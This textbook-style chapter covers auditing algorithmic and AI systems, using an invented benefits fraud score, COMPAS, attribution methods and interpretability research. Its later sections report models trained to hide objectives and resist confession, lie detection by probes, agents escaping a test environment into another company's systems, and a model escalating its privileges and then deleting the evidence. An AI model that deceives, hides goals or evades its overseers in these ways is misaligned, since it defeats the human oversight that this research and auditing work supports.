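The head of fraud checks at the invented benefits office now has a model card, a log and a complaint, and wants an outside auditor to find out whether the fraud score is fair. An auditor who accepted that request unchanged could work for months without reaching a verdict, because nobody has said what would count as unfair or which parts of the office's work the audit covers. The two of them have to agree on both points, and on what the auditor may see, before testing starts.

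### Governance, empirical and technical audits

The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) brings together the British regulators for competition, finance, data protection and communications. Its 2022 discussion paper, *Auditing algorithms*, distinguishes three kinds of audit.

A governance audit checks whether an organisation has suitable policies and follows them. At the benefits office, the auditor would search the log for caseworkers who broke the model card's rule against refusing an application because of its score.

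An empirical audit measures a system's effects from its inputs and outputs. Britain's advertising watchdog did this when it created simulated children online to see whether gambling adverts reached them.

A technical audit examines the data, code and methods behind a system. Australia's competition regulator inspected the hotel site Trivago's algorithms and found that the algorithms favoured hotels that paid Trivago higher commissions. A traveller might have noticed that the cheapest rooms were not at the top of the list, but could not have known why.

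An empirical audit can find a problem but usually cannot explain it, so DRCF suggests that regulators could start with one and follow with a technical audit if needed. That order suits the benefits office, which can count flags from its log in an afternoon. The office also needs at least a small governance audit, because flag rates would not reveal the caseworker who gave "high score" as a reason for a refusal.

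### Turning a worry into a question with a pass mark

An audit without commonly agreed standards can offer advice but not assurance, according to DRCF. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, show how to state a standard precisely enough to test it. They write each requirement as a number g that must not exceed zero. For a gap between two groups,

g = |p_A − p_B| − η

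where p_A and p_B are the shares of each group that the system flags, and η is the largest difference the standard allows. The fraud score flags 12% of group A and 9% of group B, so g = 0.03 − η. If the standard allows a difference of 2 percentage points, the score fails. If it allows 5, the score passes.

Statistical analysis cannot determine which tolerance is right. Because the office already knows its flag rates, anyone there who picks a tolerance now also decides the audit's result. The office should take the tolerance from a law or a published standard, or let somebody with no stake in the result choose it.

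The plan also has to specify what happens when the evidence is inconclusive. Suppose the tolerance is 2 points and the auditor gets only 400 applications from each group, with 48 flags in group A and 36 in group B. The gap in this sample is 3 points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about −1 to 7, so the auditor cannot show whether the true gap is above or below 2 points. The office then passes if it is presumed to comply until someone proves otherwise, and fails if it has to prove that it complies.

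With all 20,000 applications, the interval narrows to between 2.2 and 3.8 points, and the office fails either way. An office that is presumed compliant therefore has a reason to hand over as little data as possible. Cen and Alur see this incentive in New York City's Local Law 144, which requires employers to get an independent bias audit of automated hiring tools. The city's rules call for enough data to be "statistically significant" but do not specify which presumption applies. A significant result can count against a presumption but cannot confirm it. If a tool is presumed fair and is in fact fair, collecting more data will not produce the significant result that the rules seem to demand.

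The auditor should also list the questions in advance. If an auditor runs 20 independent tests on a perfectly fair system, and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%.

### Setting the boundary

Auditing only the score can give a different answer from auditing everything the office does with it. The refusal and appeal figures below are invented, like the rest of the example, and each group has 10,000 applications.

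| | Group A | Group B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model flags the application | 1,200 (12%) | 900 (9%) | 1.33 |
| Staff refuse it after a flag | 300 (3%) | 270 (2.7%) | 1.11 |
| The refusal survives any appeal | 240 (2.4%) | 120 (1.2%) | 2.00 |

By DWP's standard of 0.80 to 1.25, the model has a disparity, the staff's decisions mostly remove it, and the appeals create a larger one. Perhaps fewer people in group A appeal, which the auditor could check. An auditor who looked only at the model would recommend retraining it and miss the appeals stage, which does the most harm.

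The DRCF uses the term "decision architecture" for the whole process around an algorithm, including human review, and regulators care about all of it. Cen and Alur point out that Local Law 144 does not specify whether an audit covers the hiring tool, the entire hiring process or some part of it. An employer can therefore choose the boundary that gives the best result.

If the audit is meant to explain a disparity, its boundary should include the training data. An auditor who left the data out would not find the benefits office's mislabelled withdrawn applications. The plan should also name the model version and the period covered, because retraining can invalidate earlier results and some models are retrained daily. A wider boundary costs more and requires cooperation from more departments.

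### An audit before release

Raji, Smart and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, describe an internal audit in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020). An organisation's own staff carry it out while a product is still in development. The initials of the audit's five stages form its name, SMACTR.

| Stage | What the auditors do | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Establish the product's purpose and the principles it has to meet | An ethical review and a social impact assessment, based on the product team's requirements |
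| Mapping | Find out who is building what, interview them, and start listing ways the system could fail | A map of the people involved, an overview of the system, interview records |
| Artifact collection | Check that the development documents exist, and get missing ones written | A checklist, plus the product team's model cards and datasheets |
| Testing | Try to make the system fail, starting with the most serious risks | Test results and a chart ranking risks by likelihood and severity |
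| Reflection | Compare the results with the principles and advise on release | A plan for fixing problems, written with the engineers, a file on the design's history, and a summary report |

The practice of listing possible failures comes from safety engineering and is standard in fields such as aerospace. The list lets the auditors spend their testing time on the failures that would matter most.

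Raji and colleagues illustrate the stages with an imaginary consultancy and two clients. One client wants a photo booth that takes a picture when the customer smiles. By mapping the possible failures, the consultancy finds that even this seemingly harmless product would work badly for some autistic people and for people from cultures where smiling habits differ. The datasheet shows that nearly 78% of the faces in the training data belong to people aged 45 or under. The consultancy might train the detector on more varied faces, or leave the automatic trigger off unless the customer turns it on. The other client wants to screen reports of child abuse. The audit might end in cancelling that project, because a false alarm can break up a family and a missed case can lead to a child's death.

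It is much easier to cancel a project after an audit if nobody depends on it yet and it hasn't hurt anyone. Internal auditors can also examine training data and intermediate versions of the model, and question engineers while they still remember the reasons for their decisions. Verma and colleagues add that when outside auditors arrive after release, repairs may come late and the harm spreads in the meantime. At the benefits office, an early test with a blank address field would have revealed the 60 extra points before any applicant was wrongly flagged.

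Internal auditors share their employer's interests, as Raji and colleagues admit. According to Verma and colleagues, outsiders tend not to find such audits credible, partly because organisations rarely tell them the results. Raji and colleagues illustrate their method with two hypothetical clients, which shows how it works but not how many problems it catches. They also don't specify how close to equal a system's performance must be across groups to pass. They expect engineers to ask this, but reply only that ethics could develop thresholds like those in safety engineering.

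Auditors cannot observe how staff use a system until it is released, so the benefits office would need an audit after release as well as before. The later audit could use a lighter version of the five stages, as long as the analyst who built the score does not run it.

### Levels of access

The question and the boundary determine what the auditor has to see. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines four main forms of access. Each would give an auditor of the fraud score the following.

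| Access | What it allows | For the invented fraud score |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Submitting inputs and seeing outputs | Whether a made-up application gets a flag |
| Grey-box | Seeing some internal information too, such as the probabilities behind an output | The score of 640 beside the threshold of 600 |
| White-box | Seeing and using everything inside the model | The weight the model gives to each answer |
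| Outside-the-box | Seeing training data, code, documents and internal test results, and getting help from developers | Past cases, the analyst's notes, and the analyst |

Even one more level of access can help. Applications that score 601 and 900 both get a flag, and only an auditor who sees the scores knows that the first was a borderline case.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) treats black-, grey- and white-box access as cumulative and outside-the-box access as separate, so an auditor might receive every document about a model and still be unable to query it. Other papers use these terms differently. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), an investigator with grey-box access has the logs and prompts of a bought-in model but none of its internals. An audit plan should therefore list the items the auditor needs, such as "the score for each application", rather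 than rely on a label such as "grey-box".

*Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) observes that internal teams have the deepest technical access, while outside researchers and users often see behaviour that controlled tests miss. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, developers of the most advanced AI models decide how much access outsiders get, and often give them only black-box access.

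*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) proposes matching access to risk. Black-box access with minimal information might be enough for a small update to an existing model, but a large jump in ability would require grey-box access and much more information.

### Whether outputs are enough

Casper and colleagues argue that querying a system is not enough for a rigorous audit. A system has far too many possible inputs to try them all, so the auditor has to guess which ones matter. If a model fails on one input in 10,000, an auditor who tries 1,000 at random has about a 90% chance of seeing no failure. Querying can therefore prove that a failure exists, but it can rarely prove that there are none. A developer who knows the test questions can also correct those answers without fixing the underlying flaw.

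With white-box access, the auditor can calculate which small changes to an input push the model most strongly towards a mistake, and use this to search for failures rather than find them by chance. The auditor can also train the model a little further to see whether a dangerous ability the developer suppressed comes back.

Another of their examples is a chatbot that may flatter its users' politics. An auditor with only outside access can do no more than collect conversations and look for flattery, but one with inside access can test whether they can predict from the model's internal values if the user is conservative or liberal. If they can't, the model is much less likely to be adjusting its answers to the user's politics.

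Documents and data also help by showing what the developers chose. Around 2017, Facebook gave emoji reactions five times the weight of likes in its news feed, which amplified emotional posts. Cen and Alur think an early audit of that choice might have made the company justify or drop it.

This case is strongest for rare failures in large, general-purpose models and weaker for questions about averages, such as the fraud score's flag rates. Cen and Alur call black-box access the minimum for a meaningful audit because it gives evidence about the model in use, whereas the same training data can produce many different models. The same test also works on systems with different designs. They doubt that an audit under Local Law 144 needs more than black-box access and suitable test data, since the law concerns outcomes. But they agree that an auditor cannot tell from outputs what the developers intended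 or whether they followed good practice.

White-box methods have limits too. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has worked out how to analyse a large model's internals thoroughly. In their survey, some of the best attacks on closed models were developed on open models and then tried on the closed ones. An auditor with black-box access can do the same.

### Why developers refuse

Developers object that access could expose trade secrets, personal data and security weaknesses. Cen and Alur think the training procedure is probably the most valuable secret behind a commercial product. Anyone who copied a powerful model's internal values could run it without the developer's safeguards. For the benefits office, the main concern would be exposing the personal details of thousands of applicants.

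In 2021, while lobbying over the EU's AI Act, Google argued that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to its source code. That is a reasonable point about source code, but it doesn't justify withholding the trained model.

Casper and colleagues propose safeguards to address developers' fear of leaks. An auditor can send a test for the developer to run on the model's internals, and receive the results without receiving the model. An auditor who needs more freedom can work in a secure room on the developer's premises, much as international inspectors visit nuclear sites. Confidentiality agreements can also deter leaks, as they do in financial auditing. These safeguards are not foolproof, because certain internal values would let a clever auditor reconstruct parts of the model. But developers regularly hire researchers from their competitors,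 so staff who change jobs may be a greater risk than auditors. Developers may also fear that an audit will find something embarrassing, and a secure room would not address that concern.

One investigation shows how narrow the agreed access can be. In 2026, autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing website. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that three researchers conducted the only external investigation, working at OpenAI's offices for six days. They had seven questions, agreed in advance, and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

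### What extra access buys

In the same paper, published in November 2026, Goyal and colleagues measured how much access improves an audit, and compared it with two other resources an auditor can ask for, data and computing power. They measured data as the number of queries to the model or of recorded conversations with it, and represented computing power by the size of the auditor's own model. For each of three tasks, they trained a small neural network, called a probe, to do the auditor's job with different combinations of access, data and computing power. They ran every combination 64 times.

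In the first task, the probe estimated a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small models on artificial data and measured each one's true gap. They scored the probe by its mean absolute error, the average distance between its estimates and the true gaps. An estimate of 0.07 for a true gap of 0.03 is off by 0.04, or 4 percentage points.

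Using more queries, up to 100 per estimate, cut the error by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe was reasonably large. A larger probe cut it by 0.02 to 0.10, and deeper access to the model cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is the difference between two average outputs, and the main difficulty is having too few outputs to average. With 50 applications from each group, the benefits office's 3-point gap would have a standard error of about 6 points, so the auditor should ask for more applications first.

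The second task was to catch a developer who answers the auditor's input with the model's response to a different input. Goyal and colleagues made the substitution hard to spot by choosing a similar input that led to the opposite decision with about the same confidence. They scored the probe by AUROC, the chance that it rates a randomly chosen substituted answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1.

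When the probe had access only to the model's decisions, it stayed at about 0.5 however much data or computing power it had. On average, the model's raw score added 0.08, the internal layer nearest the output another 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input 0.05. The layer nearest the input probably helps because it still carries details of what the model received, which do not match what the auditor sent. Together, these gains bring the total to only about 0.69. More queries helped up to about 100 per model.

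The third task used four open language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Each model judged whether statements were true, sometimes under instructions to deceive. A wrong answer counted as a lie if the model had those instructions and judged the same statement correctly without them. The probe's input was the question and the reply, without the instructions. Its average AUROC depended on access and data as follows.

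| | 100 conversations | 3,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|
| No internal layers | About 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One internal layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

The probe did slightly better with one internal layer and 100 conversations than with no internal layers and 3,000 conversations. Each further layer added 0.01 or less. But from the text of the replies alone, the probe reached 0.91 on Gemma and only 0.78 on Mistral, so a rule about access that suited one model could be quite wrong for the other. On Mistral, more data could make up for the missing layers.

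With full access and the most data, the probe's average fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on kinds of lie it had not trained on. When a model under pressure to avoid harm gave a different answer from its usual one, the probe did no better than chance on Llama and Mistral. More data often made the results on new kinds of lie slightly worse, and for some kinds so did more access. The probe may have learned to detect that a model has instructions to lie, rather than that it is lying. An auditor who relied on the 0.99 figure would be badly overconfident, because nobody can tell in advance which kind of lie a model will produce.

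### Bargaining over access

These results give auditors and developers more to negotiate than whether to open the model. If a developer refuses to reveal internal values, an auditor studying average outcomes can ask for more queries instead and lose little. An auditor who suspects substituted answers should not accept that trade, because no number of decisions helped without internal values. One layer near the output may be enough to look for lies, so the developer could keep the rest private.

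The exact exchange rates will not carry over to other audits. The models in the first two tasks had only five inputs each. The probes learned from examples with known answers, which real auditors often lack, and a better method might extract more from the same access. But the charts comparing resources show the best of 64 runs on the test data, which overstates the probes' performance. Goyal and colleagues did not test the value of documents, training data, staff interviews or the white-box searches for rare failures that matter most to Casper and colleagues. A developer therefore cannot fairly cite the small benefit of access in the fairness task as a reason to refuse them.

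For the benefits office, the auditor can measure the flag gap without access to the model's internals, using the log of all 20,000 applications and each applicant's group. To find out why group A gets more flags, the auditor should ask for the weights, the training data and a day with the analyst. If the office had bought the score and the supplier refused to reveal the weights, the auditor could ask to submit several thousand made-up applications and see the score for each. The audit report should then state what the auditor asked for and did not get, so that readers can tell whether the auditor looked for a problem and found none or was unable to look.

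## Testing a model through its outputs, explanations and internals

Once the benefits office and its auditor have agreed on a question, a standard and the auditor's access, the auditor can study the flags that the invented fraud score produces, ask why one application got its score, or look at the numbers inside the model. Flags are the best place to start, because they are what applicants experience and the auditor can count them without the analyst's help.

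### Sampling real cases

The office's log covers all of last year's 20,000 applications, but auditors often have to work from a sample. A researcher outside the office may get only a few hundred records, and somebody who wants to know whether the flags were right has to read case files by hand. The gap between two groups in a sample differs by chance from the true gap. If the sample has n_A cases from group A and n_B from group B, and the score flags shares p_A and p_B of them, the 95% confidence interval for the gap is roughly

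(p_A − p_B) ± 1.96 × √[p_A(1 − p_A)/n_A + p_B(1 − p_B)/n_B]

The square root is the standard error, which measures how much the gap typically varies across random samples. About 95% of random samples give an interval that contains the true gap.

Suppose the auditor samples 250 cases from each group and finds flag rates of 12% for group A and 9% for group B. The standard error of the difference is √(0.1056/250 + 0.0819/250), or about 0.027, so the 95% confidence interval is 3 ± 5.4 points. It runs from −2.4 to 8.4, so the score might flag group A far more often than group B or slightly less often. With 1,000 cases from each group, the interval is 3 ± 2.7 points, which is narrow enough to show that a gap exists, but not whether it exceeds a tolerance of 2 points. Determining that would take about 7,200 cases per group, because halving the interval's width requires four times as many cases.

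An auditor who expects a 3-point gap should also allow for sampling variation. With 800 cases per group, the confidence interval around a measured gap of exactly 3 points would just exclude zero, but about half of all samples would show a smaller gap and fail to detect it. An 80% chance of detecting the gap requires about 1,640 cases per group.

The interval accounts only for chance variation in which files are sampled. If the office picks which files to hand over, collecting more of them makes a wrong answer look more certain, so the auditor should draw the sample at random from the whole log.

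Staff check only the applications that the score flags, so their findings also can't show how much fraud it misses. The auditor can ask them to check a random sample of unflagged applications too. If they check 300 and find no fraud, the true share of fraud among unflagged applications could still be as high as about 1% (3 divided by 300), or 179 people.

### Paired tests and simulated users

In a paired test, the auditor submits the same case twice with one detail changed. Researchers have long tested employers this way, by sending them matching CVs under different names. For the fraud score, the auditor could make up 400 applications and submit each one twice, once with a surname typical of group A and once with a surname typical of group B. If 12 applications are flagged only under the group A surname and none only under the group B surname, the gap is 12/400, or 3 percentage points. The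 surname must have caused it because nothing else changed.

Pairing also makes the estimate more precise. If b applications get a flag only in the first version and c only in the second, the standard error for n pairs is

√[b + c − (b − c)²/n] / n

Here the interval is 3 ± 1.7, whereas two separate samples of 400 would give 3 ± 4.2. Pairing narrows the interval because it removes the differences between applicants, which cause most of the variation between samples. If the system is a language model whose output is partly random, the auditor has to submit each version several times.

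But a paired test can find no difference even though the score flags one group more often. Suppose the surname has no effect, and last year's real applications look like this.

| (All figures invented) | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Address box blank | 528 flags in 1,600 (33%) | 132 flags in 400 (33%) |
| Address box filled in | 672 flags in 8,400 (8%) | 768 flags in 9,600 (8%) |
| All applications | 1,200 flags in 10,000 (12%) | 900 flags in 10,000 (9%) |

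The score treats the two groups the same once the auditor separates people who left the box blank from those who filled it in. Group A gets more flags because its members leave the box blank four times as often, and the model treats a blank as 0 months. An auditor who ran only the paired test would miss this difference and clear the score, while counting flags alone would not show how to fix it. With both results, the auditor can tell the office to get the missing answers and can ask why so many people in group A leave the box blank.

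Some systems respond to a person's behaviour over time, so the auditor has to simulate a user. For a chatbot, another AI model can play that role. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tried this in *AuditBench* on language models they had trained to hide a particular habit. They gave an AI investigator summaries of 50 conversations conducted by Petri, a program that expands short instructions into long exchanges with the model under test. With the summaries, the investigator recognised excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 attempts, compared with 17 when it could only chat with the model directly. But the summaries cut its successes from 60 to 37 when the hidden habit was a concern with animal welfare.

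Petri's standard instructions mostly concern high-stakes sabotage, so its simulated users rarely led the conversation towards animals. Tests with simulated users can prove that a failure is possible, but they can't measure how often real users would encounter it, and they will probably miss failures that nobody thought to put in the script.

### When a gap is unfair: the COMPAS dispute

An auditor who has established a real gap still has to decide whether it is unfair. The best-known argument about this concerns the American bail score COMPAS. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes the journalists' audit of COMPAS, done without help from its maker, Northpointe. They obtained the scores of 18,610 people through a public records request in Broward County, Florida, and kept the 11,757 whom the county had scored before trial. They then matched the scores to public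 criminal records by name and date of birth. They checked 400 of the matches and found that 3.75% were wrong.

COMPAS rates defendants from 1 to 10, and the journalists treated any score above 4 as a prediction of reoffending. They counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending and had enough follow-up information on 7,214 people.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended | 51% | 39% |
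| Rated higher-risk, among those who did not reoffend | 45% | 23% |
| Rated low-risk, among those who did reoffend | 28% | 48% |
| Reoffended, among those rated higher-risk | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded from the two middle rows that the score was biased against black defendants. Northpointe replied that a rating meant about the same thing for both groups, as the last row suggests, and that a judge who relied on it would treat them equally.

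Both sides had their figures right, and no change to the score could have satisfied them both. Suppose that a share r of a group reoffends, the score catches a share t of the reoffenders, and a share v of its higher-risk ratings turn out to be right. For each correct rating there are (1 − v)/v wrong ones, so the share of non-reoffenders whom the score wrongly rates as higher-risk is

[r/(1 − r)] × [(1 − v)/v] × t

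If the score is equally good for both groups, with v and t both 60%, the formula gives 42% for a group in which 51% reoffend and 26% for a group in which 39% reoffend. The difference comes entirely from r. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) contains a more general proof that a score can meet both kinds of standard only if it predicts perfectly or the groups reoffend at the same rate. *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (2017) also concludes that a score generally cannot meet every fairness standard at once.

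The journalists mistakenly kept some people who had reoffended but whom the county had scored too recently for a full two-year follow-up, while removing similar people who had not reoffended. According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), this error raised the overall reoffending rate in their data from 36.2% to 45.1%. It also changed the share of higher-risk ratings that turned out right, the figure Northpointe relied on. It had little effect on the two error rates, so ProPublica's main finding stands.

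A deeper problem is that both sides counted arrests rather than crimes. If the police arrest black people more readily for the same conduct, the 51% is too high, and some ratings counted as correct reflect this difference in policing.

The benefits office faces the same difficulty. In the audit plan's invented figures, staff refused 300 of group A's 1,200 flagged applications (25%) and 270 of group B's 900 (30%). The score therefore seems to be less accurate for group A and to flag it too readily. But only 240 of group A's refusals (20% of its flagged applications) and 120 of group B's (13%) stood after any appeals, and by that measure the score is more accurate for group A. If people in group A appeal less often, the second comparison counts uncorrected mistakes as fraud. The auditor cannot choose between the two comparisons without checking a sample of refusals that nobody appealed.

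The standard should depend on whom an error harms. A judge who reads a risk score needs it to mean the same thing for everyone. An honest applicant cares more about the chance of a needless check, which favours comparing how often honest people are flagged in each group. If the refusals that survived appeal were the right ones, the score wrongly flagged 960 people in group A and 780 in group B. Because nearly everyone in both groups is honest, that comes to nearly 10% and 8% of honest people. The gap has shrunk from 3 percentage points to about 2, which is the limit the audit plan allows.

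### Dividing a score among its inputs

The refused applicant wants to know what caused one particular flag, which none of these averages would show. The usual technique is feature attribution, which divides a score among the inputs so that the office can tell the applicant how many points came from each answer. The most common version uses Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide the winnings of a game among cooperating players.

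The method imagines the applicant's answers arriving one at a time, and gives each answer credit for the change in score when it arrives. The credit may depend on the order, so the method averages over every possible order. For an input i among n inputs, the value is

φ_i = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where the sum covers every set S of the other inputs, |S| is the number of inputs in S, and v(S) is the score when the model knows only the answers in S and uses typical values for the rest.

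Suppose the office replaces its weighted sum with a more complicated model that has two inputs, the address box and whether the applicant has just changed jobs. A typical applicant scores 520. A blank address alone leaves the score at 520, a new job alone raises it to 580, and both together raise it to 640.

| Order of arrival | Credit for blank address | Credit for new job |
|---|---|---|
| Address, then job | 0 (520 to 520) | 120 (520 to 640) |
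| Job, then address | 60 (580 to 640) | 60 (520 to 580) |
| Average (Shapley value) | 30 | 90 |

The two values add up to 120, which is the difference between this applicant and a typical one. Only this method has this property while also giving equal values to inputs that have the same effect, giving zero to inputs that never affect the output, and producing values that add up consistently when two models are combined. Many researchers prefer it for this reason.

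But the applicant could easily draw the wrong conclusion from these values. Filling in the address lowers the score to 580, below the threshold of 600, and removes the flag. Subtracting the 30 points attributed to the blank address would give 610, which wrongly suggests that the flag would stay. The results differ because the 30 points are an average that includes a case that doesn't apply to this applicant, in which the address is blank but there is no new job. To find out what would have changed the decision, the office has to change the answer and run the model again, as the reviewer did with the log.

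Attributions can be unfaithful to a model in other ways. With 20 inputs there are more than a million sets S, so software usually estimates the values from a sample of them. The values for the same score also depend on what the software counts as typical. If it fills in each missing answer independently, it may create impossible applicants, such as an 18-year-old with 30 years at one address, whose scores don't show how the model treats real applicants. If it fills in only plausible combinations, an input the model never uses can get credit because it is correlated with one the model uses.

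Either version of the method can mislead an auditor looking for discrimination. One gives group membership a value of zero because it is not an input, even if postcode serves as a proxy for it. The other may give group membership a large value, making it look as if the model uses it directly.

In the COMPAS dispute, for example, ProPublica fitted a simple statistical model to the scores and found that black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get a higher rating, after adjusting for age, sex, past crimes and later reoffending. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, objected that the journalists had grouped ages into three broad bands, while COMPAS seems to depend on age in a more complicated way. Black defendants in Broward County were younger on average, so a model with crude age bands could attribute part of the effect of age to race. ProPublica's error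 rates do not depend on that model, so the objection does not affect them.

### Rudin's argument for interpretable models

In 2019 Rudin argued that organisations should stop trying to explain black boxes in high-stakes decisions and instead use models that people can read directly. If an explanation matched the black box in every case, the organisation could use the explanation as its model. If it doesn't, it is wrong about some people, and nobody can tell which from the explanation alone. An explanation that is faithful for 90% of flagged applications would give the benefits office a false reason for about 210 of its 2,100 flags each year.

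Rudin also finds that a carefully built simple model usually predicts about as well as a complicated one when the data is a table of meaningful quantities, such as ages and numbers of past offences. She therefore rejects the usual defence of black boxes, that simple models predict less well. COMPAS can use as many as 137 pieces of information, but a short rule produced by Rudin and her colleagues was about as accurate on the Broward County data. The rule predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three past offences, and for anyone with more than three. A defendant can check such a rule in a minute and point out if a clerk entered the wrong number of offences.

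Many systems, however, do not work from tables. Nobody has written a short rule that recognises a tumour in a scan or understands a letter from an applicant. Rudin has worked on image models that justify a result by pointing to similar past examples, but a large language model has no readable equivalent. Where no readable model exists, the choice is between using a black box and doing the job some other way.

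Others defend imperfect explanations because they can still lead to a discovery. An attribution that gives the blank address 30 points is misleading as an answer, but it would prompt a good auditor to fill in the address and see whether the result changes. Rudin's objection is strongest when an organisation presents the explanation to the applicant as the reason for the decision, and much weaker when an auditor uses it to decide what to test next.

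People may also fail to benefit from a model they can read. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked volunteers to estimate the prices of New York flats with help from a model. Those who could see how a simple model worked were better at predicting its output but worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because the extra detail distracted them. A readable rule can also be unfair. Idaho's budget tool seems to have been a weighted sum, and the state still could not justify its cuts.

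For a fraud score, Rudin seems to be right. The data is a table, a few hundred lines of code can produce both an interpretable model and a complicated one, and the office can compare them on the same past applications. If the complicated model finds five more cases of fraud a year, somebody has to argue that those five cases justify being unable to tell 2,100 people why the office is checking them. If it finds 100 more, the choice is harder, but the office at least knows how many cases it would miss by using the model it can explain.

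### Searching a model for a hidden objective

A weighted sum is easy to interpret because each weight applies to a named question. A large language model has billions of weights, and it computes intermediate numbers, called activations, that a person can't understand just by looking at them. Interpretability research tries to work out what these activations represent. Auditors are interested in this research because a model's answers may give no sign of the objective it is pursuing.

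In 2025 Marks and colleagues ran an auditing game, in which they gave a language model a hidden objective and had teams look for it. Goyal and colleagues report that a team with access to the model's weights and training data found the objective, and the team that could only query the model did not. The game is a good argument for giving auditors deep access, but the result alone doesn't show how much of the success came from reading the model's internals and how much from searching its training data. With only a few teams, the result also depends on their skill.

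Sheshadri and colleagues compared tools on a much larger scale. They made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, secret loyalty to a country or opposition to AI regulation. Half learned the behaviour from sample conversations, and half from invented documents that described it. The team then trained every model not to confess. An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. Each investigation counted as a success if any of the investigator's ten final guesses was right, which is a generous test.

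| Tools added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Summaries of conversations with simulated users | 30.9% |
| Adjusting activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |
| A helper AI that writes the first words of the model's replies | 51.6% |
| A helper AI that gets the model to write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| A helper AI that gives the model plain text to continue, outside any chat | 58.0% |

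The three best tools needed no access to the model's internals. They worked by getting the model out of the assistant role, in which it had learned to keep its secret. When the investigator had to use the same techniques without the helper AI, it did no better than with chat alone. The improvement therefore came from the helper, which wrote and ran many varied prompts at once.

Tools that used a model's internals helped only with the easier models. On models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models that had learned from conversations, the rate stayed at about 34%. The best black-box tool succeeded more than 80% of the time on models that had learned from documents, but its advantage largely disappeared on models that had learned from conversations and had the stronger training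 against confession.

This result can be reconciled with the auditing game, which it appears to contradict. Sheshadri and colleagues gave their investigator no training data. Most of their tools for reading internals also used 50 general-purpose prompts, and a secret loyalty may leave little trace in a model's activations while it answers an unrelated question. They also found that a tool could produce good evidence without helping, because the investigator seldom used the tool, could not separate the evidence from noise, or failed to form a guess from it. A more capable investigator might do better with the same tools. In the access experiments by Goyal and colleagues, internals were valuable for detecting lies, but the probe was built to detect them.

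### Reading activations as text

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer technique that turns activations into sentences. Anthropic trains two language models together. The verbaliser receives an activation and writes a description of it, and the reconstructor tries to recover the activation from that description alone. Training rewards both models when the recovered activation is close to the original, so the description has to carry information about the activation. This training does not require anyone to supply correct descriptions, which nobody knows.

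Anthropic used the technique to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but its output did not mention this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues confirmed such findings by other methods. In an automated test, investigators with the technique's descriptions were better than those without them at working out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model. They could succeed without the model's training data, which partly answers the question the auditing game left open.

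*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) reports that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview devised a way to give itself more privileges on a computer and then removed the evidence. The autoencoder's descriptions presented the clean-up as an attempt to avoid detection. An auditor with only a log of the model's actions would have seen the deletion but not its purpose.

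The descriptions also contain false statements, and a good reconstruction score does not rule them out. Suppose the verbaliser always swaps the words "honest" and "deceptive", and the reconstructor has learned to read them that way. The reconstruction would then be perfect even though every description was false. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) proves that no reconstruction score can certify that a description is true, because the score does not depend on what the words ordinarily mean.

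Invented details can slip in more easily than reversed meanings. If "a nurse asks about dosage" and "a nurse in Leeds asks about dosage" lead to the same reconstruction, training does not penalise the invented "in Leeds". *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) identifies this as a flaw in the training objective that a larger model would not fix. Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that further training made descriptions more useful for predicting a model's behaviour but also increased the number of unsupported details. Chen reduced this problem by training on the whole range of activations that would fit a description, which slowed the growth in unsupported details and kept the descriptions useful.

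Bazzani and Mossing tried another remedy, in which a second AI rewarded true statements and penalised false ones. This made the descriptions substantially more accurate when they used it briefly at the end of training, but using it throughout made the descriptions vague, because a description with no specific claims can't be penalised as false.

They also tested whether descriptions answer the questions auditors ask. In one test, the small open model Qwen3-8B answered 30 multiple-choice questions in which a black square marked the right option, then one in which it marked a wrong option. When the model got the last question wrong, the auditor had to decide whether the square caused the mistake or the model would have made it anyway. Neither better input to the verbaliser nor training beyond the first fifth improved the results. Bazzani and Mossing suspect that the activations may contain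 little information about what the model would have done otherwise.

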